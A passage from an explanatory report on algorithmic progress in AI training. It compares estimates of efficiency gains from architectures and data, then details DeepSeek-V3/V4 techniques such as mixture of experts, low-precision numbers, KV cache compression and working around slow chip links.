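The modern transformer and one that lacked the four later changes had nearly the same scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. The optimizers tested also differed little in how they scaled. Most of the improvements examined seem to save about the same share of compute at every size, but the switch to the transformer is an exception.

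Gundlach and colleagues identify one other exception, a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the compute lost by following the older advice is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. They caution that for many older models, nobody knows which advice the developers followed.

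They then combine these results to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023 at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided in the older way | 352× |
| Dividing compute between parameters and text in the newer way | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at all scales, including mixture of experts at 2× | 2.6× |
| All changes together | 3,360× |

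The gains in the table multiply, so their shares of the total are calculated using logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. The yearly rate is about 2.1×. Data selection or many small, untested improvements might explain the remaining 6.5× gap to the figure from Ho and colleagues.

The total depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, so the reconstruction extends almost five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. With the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485× if the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860× if it were 25% larger. An earlier version of the paper gave more than 20,000×, partly because it extrapolated further, to about 10²³ FLOP. Anson Ho calls that extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence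 on scale could itself change with scale.

The 88% could also be too low, because it was calculated by assuming that mixture of experts gives the same 2× gain at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain over dense models kept growing with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimated 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

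Measured progress also varies so much with the baseline because gains depend on scale. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had kept one transformer design and trained it with more compute each year, its gain over the LSTM would still have risen by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary dense transformer would not have risen at all. A statistical study that attributes every gain to the calendar year would count that 63% as the result of new inventions.

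*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts improvements in a similar way. The paper calls an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit comes at high compute. From published results, it estimates gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The two compute-independent improvements with a measurable saving in operations gave about 1.7× each.

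The paper's own experiments used models of roughly 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of 3.5× in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one, so even these gains may not carry over to other sizes. Two compute-dependent techniques lowered efficiency to 0.52 and 0.67 of the baseline in the smaller model and left it close to the baseline in the larger one. The larger-model figures for these two techniques are doubtful because both ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should have meant higher efficiency. The experiments weakly support the distinction between the two kinds of technique, and the argument rests mainly on the published cases.

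### A contest to train a small model quickly

The NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence from many independent developers. Since 2024, they have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 of 2019 to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text as quickly as possible, using a server with eight H100s. The model may use about 124 million parameters per token. Every record comes with its code and training curves.

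In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) finds a total gain of roughly 30×, or about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. The yearly rate assumes that the speedrun's starting point represents the state of the art in 2019. He justifies this by the starting model's GPT-2-style design, but the model's software dated from 2024. The rate matches the 1.58× a year that he derives for models at about 10¹⁸ FLOP from the earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. He calls the match suspiciously close, but the two sources differ over the years they both cover. From 2019 to 2023, that paper's experiments imply a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun implies 6.8×.

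Gundlach had AI models estimate the number of operations behind each record, to distinguish better algorithms from faster execution. Between 2024 and 2026, faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1, and nearly all the rest of the improvement came from using fewer operations. But the starting code was already well optimised, so systems software had little room to improve it.

For the years before the contest, Gundlach compares two training runs of GPT-2's largest version. OpenAI's run cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy repeated it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes 10× of the reduction to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2× for systems software. But he calculates the hardware factor using 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100. With the dense 16-bit figure of 990, hardware accounts for about 5.5× and systems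 software for roughly 4×. He warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the comparison is too imprecise to show how much the software contributed.

The contest has other limits as a measure of progress. Its target never changes, so contestants can find tricks that work only for this model. The contest's founder says some of these tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. The contest also fixes the training data, so it doesn't measure gains from better data, which many researchers consider a major source of progress.

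### How much comes from better data

All the observational estimates count better data as algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of this measured progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now process the text heavily, add text written by other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Millidge concedes that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, citing reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers), new forms of attention and a new optimizer.

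*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Patel and Han, compares the efficiency gains from newer training data with those from newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. From the oldest to the newest, the text collections improved efficiency by 12.0× and the model recipes by 3.7×.

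Patel and Han conclude that the two sources are mostly independent, because the sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute gains overlap, however. Multiplying them gives 44×, but the newest recipe with the newest text was only about 15× more efficient than the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57× a year. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the total in the ablations.

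Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the training text carefully. A large model can absorb much more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a paper that similarly found that filtering helped at low compute but worked worse than no filtering when compute was plentiful. Patel and Han also point out that model research may have mattered most by keeping very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. They didn't test synthetic text.

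Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained on the same text many times. Gundlach suspects that better text accounted for a gain of about 2× to 4× for the same amount of text, and attributes the rest to better use of it. Gundlach and colleagues also report that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one newer dataset claim 10×.

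The choice of test explains some of this disagreement. Training on carefully chosen text can raise a model's score on school-style questions without making it better at predicting text in general. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. Anson Ho adds that AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more likely cause of that rise than scale-dependent algorithms.

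### The estimates side by side

| Source | What it covers | Method | Saving per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Cheapest models | 1.7× | Depends on the chosen accuracy |
| Ho and colleagues | Language pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 2–50× across model families |
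| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Cheapest models | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around his own estimate of 20× (80% interval) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Language pre-training, 2012–2023 | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× if the exponent gap changes by 25% |
| Gundlach | Small model on fixed data, 2019–2026 | Contest records | 1.6× | No interval given |
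| Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | Experiments | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Anson Ho | All training, as of early 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

The narrow interval from Patel and Han covers random variation between runs but not their choice of tests, recipes or text. More of the spread in the table comes from differences in what the researchers measured. The low figures are for small models and mostly for publicly known methods, while the high figures are for recent models and benchmark scores.

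Anson Ho's estimate of 10× a year includes gains from the later stages of training, which older studies leave out. By one set of estimates, individual techniques applied after pre-training were often worth 5× to 30×. The first reasoning models gained roughly the equivalent of 10× more pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests, though part of that gain only shifts compute from training to running the model. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, but Ho notes that their designs don't look that different. Better data and gains that depend on scale might explain such a large improvement, but he isn't sure they do.

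Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about 3× a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That matches the rounded figure for pre-training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes both figures and argues that these similar rates describe different things. In its account, running costs have fallen mostly because of distillation. Lower running costs don't necessarily reduce the compute a developer needs to train its next model.

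### What a developer short of compute can expect

The headline rates of algorithmic progress come mostly from a period when developers were also using far more compute every year. A developer whose compute stays constant can't count on the part of the gain that came from that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, eleven years of progress increase efficiency 3,360× at the largest compute budget, but perhaps only 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.3× a year instead of 2.1×. A tenfold shortage of compute takes almost nine years to make up at 1.3× a year, compared with about three at 2.1×. Forethought, using an earlier version of the paper, calculates that efficiency doubled every 7 months as compute at the frontier grew, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

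Even the slower rate mostly reflects the switch to the transformer, which every language-model developer has already made. Without another change of that size, only the reconstruction's other improvements remain, and they are small. The speedrun is more encouraging, since its contestants reached about 1.6× a year without changing the basic design.

These budgets are tiny compared with those of any serious laboratory, even one that can't buy the best chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10¹⁸ operations in about 42 minutes, and a thousand of them perform 1.3 × 10²² in about nine hours. A laboratory that trains at 10²⁴ FLOP while its rivals train at 10²⁵ can still use mixture of experts and other methods that need scale, though these may save it less compute than they save its rivals. No published experiment has measured that difference at those budgets.

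Developers with limited compute can still make full use of improvements that work at every scale. Because such improvements exist, Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if everyone's compute stopped growing. If filtering is indeed most useful in small models, better data may help these developers more than those with ample compute. Better data requires money and labour, but a smaller share of the cost goes to advanced chips. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning depends on scale. Forethought thinks it likely depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from rewards, but finds no conclusive evidence.

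The fastest rates, Scher's 16× to 60×, apply to a developer that follows others. If they hold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in seven to ten months, partly because the leader had already used compute to find out what worked, and often to produce a model that others could learn from.

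## Getting more from limited chips and memory

A developer can run only part of a model for each token, reduce the work in each operation by using numbers with fewer bits, or store less about the text the model has already processed. DeepSeek-V3 uses all three methods. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with reduced link speed, and published enough figures for readers to check much of what the methods achieved.

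### The compute and cost of the DeepSeek-V3 run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million H800 hours. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives the training compute:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the dense 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOPS per chip, the chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 33%. Zhao and colleagues report 38.9%, mainly because they also count the arithmetic in attention. Their figure of 250 billion FLOP per token gives 39% when applied to the 2.664 million hours of pre-training alone. They also measured a speed of 273 billion tokens a day, at which the whole text would take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip hours. These figures are consistent with one another, but all of them come from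 DeepSeek.

The well-known cost of $5.6 million is the 2.788 million chip hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million, extending the model to longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, since it covers only chip hours, and the breakdown has no entry for training DeepSeek-R1, which V3 learned from during post-training. Someone who already had the finished training recipe would pay roughly this much to rent the chips for one successful run.

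### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the parameters. In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced this network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. A token therefore uses 5.5% of the model's parameters.

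A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need about 4,000 billion FLOP per training token, 16 times as much as V3. But it would probably perform better than V3, so the ratio overstates the gain. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with existing dense models, including a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters that needs 394 billion FLOP per token, 1.6 times as much as V3. That model also differs from V3 in its training data and other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The estimates in the previous section, from 2× to 20×, are a better guide to that effect.

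The router can also waste hardware. If it sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts are overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise the model during training for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the correction by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underloaded ones. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and the model still weights their outputs using the original scores.

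Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic in both training and inference, but not the memory needed to hold the model. With a single user, the chips read only the active parameters for each token, but this advantage shrinks with more users. Suppose the model produces the next token for 32 users at once, and the router spreads its choices evenly. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 routed experts, but together the tokens use about 64% of them, and the chips have to read all of those.

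To spread this reading over more tokens, a company needs many users and many chips. The smallest unit that DeepSeek used to generate text with V3 had 320 H800s. In each layer, 256 of them held one routed expert each, and the other 64 held the shared expert and copies of the busiest routed experts. Even then, each expert usually had no more than 256 tokens to process at a time, and memory access still limited the speed. Splitting the experts among servers also causes heavy network traffic, which DeepSeek reduced by sending each token to at most four servers.

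### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some for its exponent, which sets the range, and some for its digits, which set the precision. V3's 8-bit format has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits. Its largest value is 448, and rounding can change a number by up to about 6%. In exchange, the numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and the H800 can multiply them twice as fast.

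Rounding errors largely cancel out when the chip adds up thousands of products, but outliers are a bigger problem. Before converting a group of numbers, the software multiplies them by one factor so that the largest becomes 448, and it stores the factor to undo this later. If the largest number in the group is 1,000, every number below about 0.002 rounds to zero. With a single factor for a whole matrix, one outlier could damage all of it. DeepSeek therefore used a separate factor for every 128 values in a token's vector and for every block of 128 × 128 parameters. V3's vectors have 7,168 values, so an outlier affects only one of a vector's 56 groups.

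The H800 also loses precision when it adds up the products, because its matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total after every 128 products to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which add in 32 bits and apply the scaling factors. Zhao and colleagues note that moving this data reduces efficiency. Nvidia's next chip generation, Blackwell, can apply such scaling factors in its matrix units.

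DeepSeek kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because the small change from a single training step would often be lost to rounding in 8 bits. The memory for a training run therefore falls by less than half. To test the effect on quality, DeepSeek trained models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens each. The loss stayed within 0.25% of that with 16-bit training.

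The gain in speed is less certain. DeepSeek calls the doubling theoretical, and it applies only to matrix multiplications. If these take 60% of the time in a 16-bit run, doubling their speed shortens the run by 30%. V3's utilisation was 33% to 39% of the 16-bit peak, while a well-tuned 16-bit run can reach 40%. The 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for some of the time V3 lost elsewhere, such as in moving tokens between experts.

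Going from 8 bits to 4 has so far mainly saved memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, that store their routed experts in 4 bits. This shrinks V4-Pro's parameters from 1.6 TB to roughly 0.8 TB. On existing chips, multiplying the 4-bit parameters by 8-bit values is no faster than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, though future chips could do it about a third more efficiently. DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit rounding during post-training so that the models could adapt to the errors, and it therefore didn't reduce the resources needed for pre-training.

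Each further halving of precision saves fewer bits, and the scaling factors take up a growing share of the total. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so DeepSeek uses smaller groups for some 4-bit data, with one 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers. This brings the actual size to 4.5 bits per number.

### Compressing the KV cache

When a model generates a new token, the attention step in every layer uses a key and a value from each earlier token. The key determines how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information it passes on. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache so the model doesn't recompute them for every new token.

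V3 has 128 attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. If every head stored its own, as in the original transformer, each token would add 32,768 numbers per layer. In Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, groups of heads share their keys and values, which reduces the total to 2,048. V3 goes further with multi-head latent attention. A trained matrix compresses the token's vector to 512 numbers, and other matrices can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads from them. The model also stores 64 numbers that encode the token's position, which makes 576 per layer. In a 16-bit format, the cache per token is:

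576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

Zhao and colleagues give the same figure and compare it with the caches of the Llama and Qwen models. The table shows how much text would fit if the developer reserved 40 GB, half the memory of an H800, for the cache.

| Model | Cache per token | Tokens that fit in 40 GB | Users with 8,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 if every head stored its own keys and values | 3,998 KB | 10,000 | 1 |
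| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 516 KB | 77,500 | 9 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 328 KB | 122,000 | 15 |
| V3 | 70 KB | 569,000 | 71 |

The same memory therefore serves almost eight times as many users with V3 as with the Llama model, or one user with a text about seven times as long. V3 accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so the cache no longer limits how long a single user's text can be.

A smaller cache also speeds up the output, because the chip has to read the whole cache for every new token. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text and the H800's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, reading the cache would take 15 milliseconds per token for Llama and 2 milliseconds for V3. Rebuilding the keys and values adds arithmetic, but a chip that is waiting for its memory has unused arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek considers the quality comparable to that of ordinary attention.

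When memory has room for more users, the chip produces more tokens each time it reads the parameters. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's H800s generated an average of 1,850 tokens per second each. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 14% of the 16-bit peak, compared with under 1% in the earlier single-user example. V3 can also predict one token further ahead and check the prediction in its next pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are right, which makes the output 1.8 times as fast.

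These gains apply to inference. During pre-training, the model processes whole passages at once and doesn't need the cache. But in reinforcement learning it must generate many answers, and Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck.

### Sparse attention

Compression makes each entry in the cache smaller, but every new token still attends to all earlier ones, so the arithmetic for a whole text grows with the square of its length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a successor to V3 that attends to only some earlier tokens. A small component called the indexer, which can use 8-bit numbers, quickly scores all earlier tokens. The main attention step then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek added this method to an existing model by first training the indexer to imitate the model's full attention, then training the whole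 model further with the selection switched on.

The method saves nothing on texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. It also doesn't shrink the cache, since any earlier token might be selected later. On very long texts, the indexer itself takes a lot of computation. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer's work still grows with the square of the length, and proposes that several layers share one selection.

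There is a limit to how many layers can share an indexer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests of such sharing on V3.2. Keeping one in eight indexers changed scores on three long-text benchmarks by less than one point. Keeping one in 32 lowered the score on the worst-affected benchmark by about 30 points, though extra training reduced that loss to about 5.

The V4 models also make the cache shorter. Some layers merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and attend only to the most relevant merged entries. Others merge far more tokens into each entry and attend to every merged entry. All layers also keep unmerged entries for the most recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, with a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per new token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%.

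These estimates apply to extremely long texts, and they count operations in 8-bit equivalents, so part of the saving comes from using numbers with fewer bits. On short texts, most of the arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters. V4-Pro has 49 billion to V3.2's 37 billion, so it needs about a third more arithmetic per token.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a model that DeepSeek released in September 2026, reports a long-range cache of only 890 bytes per token. The model's design explains the number. Only four of its 40 layers create entries for this cache, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry, so each token adds 2.5 entries on average. An entry consists of 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, all in 4 bits, and takes 356 bytes with its scaling factors:

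2.5 entries × 356 bytes = 890 bytes

A million tokens take up 0.89 GB, compared with 70 GB at V3's rate. Storing fewer numbers accounts for a factor of 22 in this 79-fold reduction, and using fewer bits for each number accounts for the rest. Each layer also keeps a separate, fixed-size cache of the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek kept this cache in 8 bits because it is more sensitive to rounding.

V4.1-Flash also reduces the arithmetic needed to read a prompt. The upper half of the network takes its long-range cache from the output of the lower half, so most prompt tokens pass through only the lower half. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each of these tokens and 16 billion for each token it writes. The saving is largest for AI agents, which read much more text than they write.

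DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many parameters, even excluding the lookup tables described below, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the compression reduced quality.

### Moving parameters to ordinary memory

Servers also contain ordinary memory, which is slower than HBM but cheaper and more plentiful. The chip may have to wait for an expert stored there, because the router chooses experts only when the token reaches their layer. The delay can be tolerable for a single user. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the full V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000 with one consumer graphics chip, whose memory is far too small to hold the model. A service with many users would need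 much faster access.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a design that avoids this delay by using lookup tables. The software turns each short sequence of tokens, such as a name, into row numbers in a table, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its calculation. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the server can work them out before the calculation starts and fetch the rows while the chip works on earlier layers. Placing the lookup in a later layer leaves more time for fetching, but the model performs better when the lookup is in an early layer.

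V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in such tables and 552 billion in the rest of the model. For each token, it reads only 48 rows of 256 numbers from the tables, about 12 KB out of 196 GB. Storing the tables in HBM would fill the memory of about two and a half H800s.

In *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026), an Engram model on four Nvidia H200s took 20 to 160 microseconds per step to fetch the rows from ordinary memory, less than 1% of the total time. But the process occupied 223 GiB of that memory, which the paper treats as the new bottleneck. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes that several servers share one pool of memory. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), such a pool is nearly as fast as each server's own memory. The same paper cites a study of scientific reasoning in which lookup memory helped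 with some inputs and hurt with others.

The saving in HBM applies mainly to inference. During training, DeepSeek spreads the tables across its AI chips. It leaves them there even when the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, because the servers might otherwise run out of ordinary memory.

Storage can also replace arithmetic. DeepSeek keeps the long-range caches of earlier requests on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so that the model doesn't have to process the same prompt again. With V4, the caches of the most recent tokens took up almost half of this storage. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek holds them in ordinary memory for a few minutes and rebuilds them if the user returns after that. Rebuilding them exactly would mean processing 128 tokens for every layer, so the software processes only the last 128 tokens in total, and the result is approximate. DeepSeek found that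 this hardly affected the quality of the answers.

### Training compute after DeepSeek-V3

Most of the new methods in V4 and V4.1-Flash make inference more efficient. Sparse attention also helps in training when the passages are long. V3 trained mostly on passages of 4,096 tokens, where attention accounted for only about a tenth of the arithmetic. V4.1-Flash started with passages of 64,000 tokens and later trained on passages of up to a million, which would have taken far more compute with full attention.

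The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, which leaves attention out, gives these figures for pre-training:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base model (the version before post-training) still beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with less than half the compute, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better data. Outside researchers haven't repeated these comparisons under controlled conditions.

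DeepSeek also used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3. At the speed of the V3 run, 2,048 H800s would need about 168 days to train V4-Pro, so DeepSeek needed more chips, faster chips or a much longer run. Despite the extra compute, *DeepSeek-V4* places V4-Pro's reasoning ability about three to six months behind the best models.

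## Coping with slow links and combining weaker chips

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 H800 chips, which had to exchange data throughout the run. The H800's links inside each server are less than half as fast as the H100's. A developer with slow links can hide much of the delay in software or choose a training method that needs fewer exchanges. Fast links, in turn, let a developer compensate for weak chips by combining more of them.

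### What the chips exchange

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the chips send one another their corrections to the parameters and apply the average, so all copies stay identical. The amount of data they send depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each chip has processed.

A dense model with 7 billion parameters is small enough to train on one H100. If each chip processes 16,384 tokens per step, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per chip, which takes 1.74 seconds at 40% utilisation. The corrections to the parameters take up 14 GB in a 16-bit format. With the usual method of averaging them across chips, each chip sends about twice that, or 28 GB.

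| Speed of each chip's link | Time to send 28 GB | Idle time if the exchange follows the calculation | Idle time if the two overlap perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s (InfiniBand, as in the V3 run) | 0.56 s | 24% | 0% |
| 5 GB/s | 5.6 s | 76% | 69% |
| 0.125 GB/s (1-gigabit internet connection) | 224 s | 99% | 99% |

A chip calculates the corrections for the last layers first, so it can send them while it works on the earlier layers. This overlap removes the whole delay if the exchange takes less time than the calculation, but it hardly helps if the exchange takes many times longer. Processing more text between exchanges also helps, until the model starts to learn less from each additional token in a step.

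If a model is too large for one chip, the developer can use pipeline parallelism, which gives each chip a few consecutive layers. For each token, a chip passes one vector to the next chip. In V3 a vector takes up 14 KB, so this traffic is light. The main loss comes from waiting. The last chips wait at the start of a step until the first small batch has passed through all the earlier stages. The first chips wait in the middle of the step, because the corrections are calculated from the last layers back to the first. With 16 stages and a simple schedule, each chip is idle for as long as it would need to process 15 small batches. If a step consists of 60 such batches, each chip is idle 20% of the time.

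Expert parallelism puts the most load on the links. DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. In all 58 layers with experts, every token's vector travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The same happens in reverse when the chips calculate the corrections. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication took about as long as the calculation. If the two had not overlapped, the chips would have been idle about half the time.

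Developers can also split individual matrices between chips (tensor parallelism), but the chips must then combine their partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided this in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow. Tensor parallelism would have reduced the memory needed on each chip, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

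### How DeepSeek worked around the H800's links

DeepSeek's main remedy for slow links was a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs a batch moving forward through the layers with one moving backward, and divides the work on each into four steps: attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' calculation, and returning the results. While data from one batch is travelling, the chip calculates for the other. DeepSeek reports that all the traffic between experts and between pipeline stages can take place during calculation, so that it adds no time.

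DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, so chips spend less time waiting for work from other stages. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for estimating this idle time. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, and half of it goes into parameter corrections that the chip can postpone, then with 16 stages the idle time falls from 45 units in the simple schedule to 14 in DualPipe. A unit is one forward pass through one stage. An earlier schedule that also postpones the corrections would reach 15, so DualPipe's advantage over that schedule comes mostly from hiding the traffic. However, DualPipe requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters and about 6% more intermediate results.

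DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. The H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, while each chip's InfiniBand card carries 50 GB/s. If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, its vector would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore placed 32 of each layer's experts on each server and limited the router to four servers per token. The vector crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips.

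This limit halves the network traffic in the worst case. If the router chose experts at random, a token's experts would be on about 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter. The router sometimes has to skip a higher-scoring expert because that expert is on the wrong server. Zhao and colleagues say they tested how this routing affects accuracy, starting with small models, but they give no figure.

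Sending the vectors to the experts in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the outgoing data. The results return in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so the two trips together carry three-quarters as much data as before. DeepSeek tried to compress the return trip with a number format of its own, and a 10-bit version was about as accurate as 16 bits. But converting the numbers added 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange, so DeepSeek dropped the idea.

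DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor clusters on each H800 to manage this traffic. These clusters pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it between memory areas and add up the experts' results, while their matrix units do almost nothing. If the speed of the arithmetic is proportional to the number of clusters, losing 15% of them makes the calculation take about 18% longer. DeepSeek calls this use of the clusters inefficient and asks chipmakers for separate communication hardware. The export rule isn't responsible for the whole loss, because H100s on the same InfiniBand network would also have had to manage traffic between servers.

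The measured times suggest that the workarounds succeeded. In a 19.9-second training step, the chips spent 14.0 seconds in the phase that combines forward and backward work and only 2.1 seconds waiting for the pipeline. Measuring how much time the slower links added overall would require timing the same run on H100s.

DeepSeek saved money on the network as well. It built eight separate networks, one for each chip position in a server, each with two layers of switches instead of three. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. Training ran at the same speed as on a more conventional layout. The design could connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

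### Joining weaker chips with faster links

Software can hide the delay from exchanging data between chips only while the chips have other work to do, so a person waiting for the next token still notices the delay from a slow link. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has focused on speeding up the links. It builds supernodes, which are clusters with links fast enough for software to treat hundreds of chips as one computer.

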